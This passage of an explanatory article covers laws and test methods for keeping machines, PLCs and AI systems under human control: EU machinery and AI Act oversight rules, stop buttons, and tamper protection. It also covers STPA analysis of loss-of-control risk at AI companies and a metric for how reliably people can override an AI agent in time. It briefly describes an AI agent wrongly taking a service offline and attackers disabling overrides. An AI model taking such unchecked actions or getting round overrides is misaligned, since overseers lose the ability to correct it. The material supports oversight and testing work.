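| Attacks | The controls withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard |
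| Limits | Neither the operator nor the machine can change settings in a way that could create a hazard |
| Evidence | The machine records interventions in its software or configuration, legitimate or not, and can show which safety software it is running |
| Log | A log of interventions and safety software versions stays enabled for five years after each upload |
| Remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines | The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position |

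Makers can meet the requirement for choosing a mode with a key switch or with a login that lets operators run the machine but lets only engineers reprogram it. The machine has to record legitimate interventions as well as illegitimate ones, because a login with an engineer's password looks the same whether the engineer or an intruder enters it.

The law requires the five-year log only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets Annex III. A utility that wants to read the log after an intrusion should secure that right in the purchase contract and keep its own copy. The five years run from each upload, so the record of a program loaded in March 2027 could disappear in March 2032 while the program is still running.

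The requirement on attacks mentions only third parties, so it does little to stop a maker from misusing its own access. The requirement on limits also restricts what people with real authority can do, such as an engineer who has been deceived or threatened.

Machines already in use are mostly unaffected. But anyone who modifies a machine in a way its maker did not plan may have to reassess its safety, as a manufacturer would. This duty applies if the change, which can be to software alone, creates or increases a danger that calls for significant new protection. For example, it could apply to a utility that reprograms a pump to restart by itself while people may be working beside it.

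### Will the rules start on time?

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The regulation as first published gave the date as 14 January, and a correction a few days later changed it.

Manufacturers wanted more time to meet the requirements on attacks and evidence. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the requirements were unclear, that the technical standards would arrive too late, and that companies would have to go through compliance twice because a broader cybersecurity law follows in December 2027. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed any delay.

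The European Commission told its advisers in April that it foresaw none, according to the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). An amendment in July changed how the regulation treats AI but did not change the January date.

The complaint about standards was fair. EN 50742, which is meant to explain how to protect machines against tampering, was due in October 2026, and IBF Solutions says it has reached its final draft. Even if it came out on time, makers would have about three months to apply it. Some would also need an outside body to assess their machines if no suitable standard covered the digital parts. But makers have known the requirements since 2023, and a machine sold during a postponement might run for 20 years without protection against tampering.

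### Stop buttons for AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee any AI system the Act classifies as high-risk, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting their weaknesses.

Both articles were due to apply to many systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

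| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 15, for listed uses such as safety components in the water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 15, for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| The Act's duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

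A PLC program that only follows rules people wrote is not an AI system under the Act. An AI system that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents would probably count as a safety component. One that schedules pumps to save electricity has no safety purpose, but it could still count if its failure would endanger people.

Operators must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A utility could not meet this requirement by naming a night operator who has never used the stop button. Operators must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

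The July amendment also exempted machinery from the AI Act's main requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, so that makers do not face two assessments. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that studies occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that workers may go without AI-specific protection until August 2028. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker and leaves no record of why.

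The gap is smaller than the article suggests. From January, a machine whose behaviour evolves as it learns must stay within its defined task and space. People must be able to correct it at all times, and it must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. It is less clear whether these rules cover a forklift whose vision system stopped learning before it left the factory.

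### Connected products and vehicles

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks, from baby monitors to PLCs. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to supply new products with secure default settings and protect commands, programs and settings against changes that the user has not authorised. Under that rule, a maker would find it hard to justify selling a PLC that accepts its first password from anyone who can reach it, as the MicroLogix did in July 2026, or switching off a customer's inverter without permission.

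Some duties already apply. Makers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, even if the product was sold years ago. The Commission published guidance for companies in July, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

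Cars, buses and lorries have their own rules, which have applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to show an approval authority that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. The authority's certificate lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must report on attacks at least once a year. UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect software updates against tampering, keep records of which software each vehicle has, and make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle with its earlier software or in a safe state.

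These regulations would not settle Ruter's concern about its Chinese buses. Regulation 155 lists dishonest employees at the manufacturer among the threats to consider, but it relies on the manufacturer to control them. If the manufacturer itself decided to disable a bus, its certificate would offer the owner little protection. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to tell the user about an update beforehand, but not to get the owner's consent.

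### American water utilities

No federal rule requires American water utilities to put passwords on their PLCs or keep the key switch in the run position. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, every five years and to prepare an emergency plan. They must certify to the EPA that they have done this, but they don't have to submit the assessment or fix the problems they find. Most of the country's public water systems are too small for the law to cover.

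The smaller utilities under that law had to certify their latest assessments by 30 June 2026, four weeks before the attacks in Minnesota. A utility could have met that deadline even if it had an open controller on the internet.

In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations challenged this in court, a judge suspended it, and the agency withdrew it that October. Some states have their own rules. Otherwise, utilities choose whether to follow federal advice or standards such as IEC 62443 and NIST's catalogue of controls.

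In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large drinking water suppliers to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. It exempts many small suppliers, so a European town with three pumping stations may face little more supervision than a similar American town. But the next pump the town buys will have to meet the Machinery Regulation, which helps even a utility without a security specialist.

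### When the duties to open and to protect conflict

European law requires makers to let people intervene and to keep intruders out, but it doesn't give either duty general priority. The two duties conflict most over stop commands.

For most machines, the European Union's machinery regulation generally allows the maker to let anyone beside the machine use the emergency stop. The regulation requires controls to withstand attacks that could create a hazard, and an unnecessary stop creates no hazard if the machine is safe at rest. It does not require an emergency stop where stopping would not reduce the danger.

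Article 15 of the AI Act is broader because it covers attempts to alter a system's performance, and a false stop alters performance even if nobody is in danger. Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a town's water pipes. A stop button that anyone could press over the internet would satisfy Article 14 but probably breach Article 15. A button in the control room and a remote stop that requires a signature would together serve both purposes.

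The rule for remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machines is harder to apply. The supervisor may give orders only while they can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through cameras. That makes sense for starting a machine, which might hit somebody. But the rule also covers stopping, so if a camera fails, the rule could prevent the supervisor from stopping a machine that is about to cause an accident. A maker can solve this by having the machine stop automatically when the supervisor can no longer see its surroundings.

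The duty to keep a learning machine correctable at all times can also conflict with the duty to protect its software. If the software's only protection is a key switch on the front panel, an urgent correction has to wait until somebody reaches the panel. The regulation sets no time limit for this, whereas California requires a remote operator to answer within 30 seconds. The maker or operator therefore has to choose a limit and show that people can meet it.

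### Testing every route

An owner can test who is able to change a controller, whatever the law requires. The test has six steps:

1. List every route that could change the controller's instructions or mode, including updates, password resets, maintenance connections, emergency access and the cabinet door. Wu and colleagues' method of finding who can act alone is a good start.
2. Write down who should succeed on each route, who should fail, and how quickly the change has to take effect.
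3. Have an authorised person try each route under realistic conditions.
4. Have someone without authority try it, for example with a genuine account that lacks the permission, a former employee's account or an unlisted computer.
5. Time each attempt until the equipment responds, and not just until the screen confirms the command.
6. Check that the log shows who did what and when, and that the person who made the change can't delete the entry.

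Some of these attempts could stop the water if they succeed. The utility should try new programs and password resets on a spare PLC and run the other tests at a quiet hour, with somebody standing at the manual switch.

The results for the pumping station might look like this:

| Route | Authorised attempt | Unauthorised attempt | Log | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop from the control room | Worked in 20 seconds | Refused | Complete | Nothing |
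| Manual switch at the station | Worked in 25 minutes, including the drive | Worked for anyone with the cabinet key | No entry | Keep the route and add a door alarm |
| Contractor's remote connection | Worked in 2 minutes | A former employee's account still worked | Showed only the contractor's name | Close the account and give each person their own |
| Emergency access | Failed because the sealed envelope held an old password | Refused | Complete | Replace the password and test again |

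Testing each route with both authorised and unauthorised users takes longer, but it can reveal false refusals and false acceptances. A security test that only attempts break-ins would have missed the problem with the emergency access, and a safety drill with authorised staff would have missed the former employee's account.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Once the routes are listed, the next step is to work out what to try on each one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method that helps. Engineers developed it to find accidents that can happen even when no part has failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a typical AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software.

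STPA looks for four kinds of unsafe control action, which the table applies to the pumping station.

| What goes wrong | Example at the station | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | Nobody can stop the pump because the login server is down | Try to stop it with the server disconnected |
| Somebody gives a command that causes harm | An engineer loads a program while firefighters are using the water | Try a genuine command at the wrong moment, on a spare PLC |
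| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff turn the key to run before checking the program for an intruder's changes | Time the steps and try them in a different order |
| A command lasts too long or ends too soon | An operator forces the pump on and nobody removes the force | Leave the force in place and see whether it expires |

A false refusal can block or delay a necessary command, and a false acceptance can let a harmful one through. But a test that only checks credentials would not catch the problem in the second row, because the engineer there is authorized to load programs.

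Carlucci and colleagues found that a correct intervention can be useless if it comes too late. They also checked AI companies' published safety documents to see who held each power. The documents identified who could expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but not who could reduce its use or pause the model. The companies may have given somebody these powers without saying so. A utility can check its own procedures in the same way, by making sure they name a person on every shift who may give each command.

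### Can the right person act in time?

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, turn human oversight into a number that an auditor can check. They write about AI agents that defend computer networks, for example by cutting off a server that seems to be under attack. If the agent mistakes planned maintenance for an attack, it can take a service offline, and a person has to step in. They define the intervention probability as

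*P*(*s*, *t*) = the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within the time limit, given its state *s* at time *t*.

The state describes how much the agent may do alone. The agent may only advise, may take actions that staff can quickly reverse, may take high-impact actions with prior authorisation, or may be halted. An auditor would estimate the probability from records of how quickly staff responded, whether the override worked and who was on call. Kang and colleagues applied the idea to two imagined failures but have not measured it in a working security centre.

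For equipment like a pump, the time limit comes from physics. Suppose the pump should stop when the tank reaches 4 metres, the tank overflows at 4.5 metres, and the water rises by 1 metre an hour. If the automatic stop fails, staff have 30 minutes. Several things have to go right in that time, and if they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

| What has to happen | Illustrative probability |
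|---|---|
| Somebody notices the alarm | 98% |
| A qualified operator is available | 95% |
| The login works | 97% |
| The stop command reaches the pump | 99% |
| **All four** | **89%** |

Kang and colleagues recommend at least two independent ways to halt an agent. At the pumping station, adding a second way to stop the pump, as reliable as the login and command together, would raise the result from 89% to 93%. A third would hardly help, because nobody will use any of them if the alarm goes unnoticed or no operator is available. Putting a second person on call would help the utility more.

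If harm would follow within two seconds, a person has practically no chance of overriding the controller, and training will not change that. The controller then needs an automatic limit, or a person must approve the action before it starts. Kang and colleagues would also suspend an agent's right to act alone if staff fail a rehearsal of undoing its actions, until they pass a new one.

### How many drills are enough?

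Kang and colleagues suggest that oversight passes if 95% of overrides happen within the time limit. A utility that stops the pump within the limit in 19 of 20 drills would barely pass, but 20 drills are too few to show that its true reliability is 95%.

To see how low it could be, suppose each drill succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least 19 successes in 20 is

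*p*²⁰ + 20 × *p*¹⁹ × (1 − *p*).

This equals 5% when *p* is about 78%. If the true reliability were any lower, a result this good would happen less than one time in 20. So 78% is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. The utility can claim with 95% confidence that the reliability is at least 78%, but not that it is at least 95%.

The calculation is simpler if every drill succeeds. With a reliability of *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. At 95% reliability, this chance first falls below 5% at the 59th drill (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%).

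| Drills | Failures | Reliability shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 78% |
| 20 | 0 | 86% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% |
| 93 | 1 | 95% |
| 299 | 0 | 99% |

At one drill a month, 59 drills would take almost five years. By then the utility would have replaced staff and equipment, so the early drills would be weak evidence about the current arrangement. Testing the parts separately is faster. Software can test the login and the connection every night, which gives 59 results in two months, while staff practise the human part less often. But showing 95% for each of two parts supports only about 90% for the whole, because both have to work.

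A utility with 40 stations could do all 59 drills in a year, a little more than one a week, but the result would describe the average station. If the manual switch at one station is broken and staff choose a station at random for each drill, there is a 22% chance that they never pick that station in 59 drills. Staff should therefore visit every station once before repeating any.

### Attackers do not choose at random

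The calculation assumes that a real emergency is like a typical drill. This is reasonable if the cause is a worn-out sensor, which can fail at any hour, but an attacker can pick the hour when the utility is weakest.

Suppose staff stop the pump in time in 98% of cases during a 40-hour working week and in 80% of cases at other times. Drills held only in working hours would suggest that staff are 98% reliable. For faults that occur at random, they would stop the pump in time in only about 84% of cases, because most of the week falls outside working hours. If an attacker waited for the weekend, the figure would be 80%, or less on a public holiday. For attacks, the utility should therefore use the lowest value of *P*(*s*, *t*) that an attacker could bring about, and hold more of its drills at the times when reliability is lowest.

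Attackers can also disable the override before they do anything else, as in the lockouts of July 2026. To prepare for this, the utility should hold some drills in which the control room has lost contact with the station, the usual password fails, or a caller with a familiar voice gives a false order.

Counting failed break-ins does not help much either. If 59 unauthorised attempts fail, the utility has shown only that those attempts fail, and an attacker who finds one route that nobody tried can use it repeatedly. Such tests are most useful when the tester looks for new routes and the utility repeats the tests after every change to its equipment or contractors.

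Most drills also involve one station at a time. Suppose a contractor looks after 12 stations, each with four hours before its tank runs low, and a crew needs 80 minutes to reach a station and start its pump by hand. One crew can start three pumps in time, so responding to an attack on all 12 stations would take four crews. A contractor with one crew could pass every drill that involves one station, but nine tanks would run low in such an attack.
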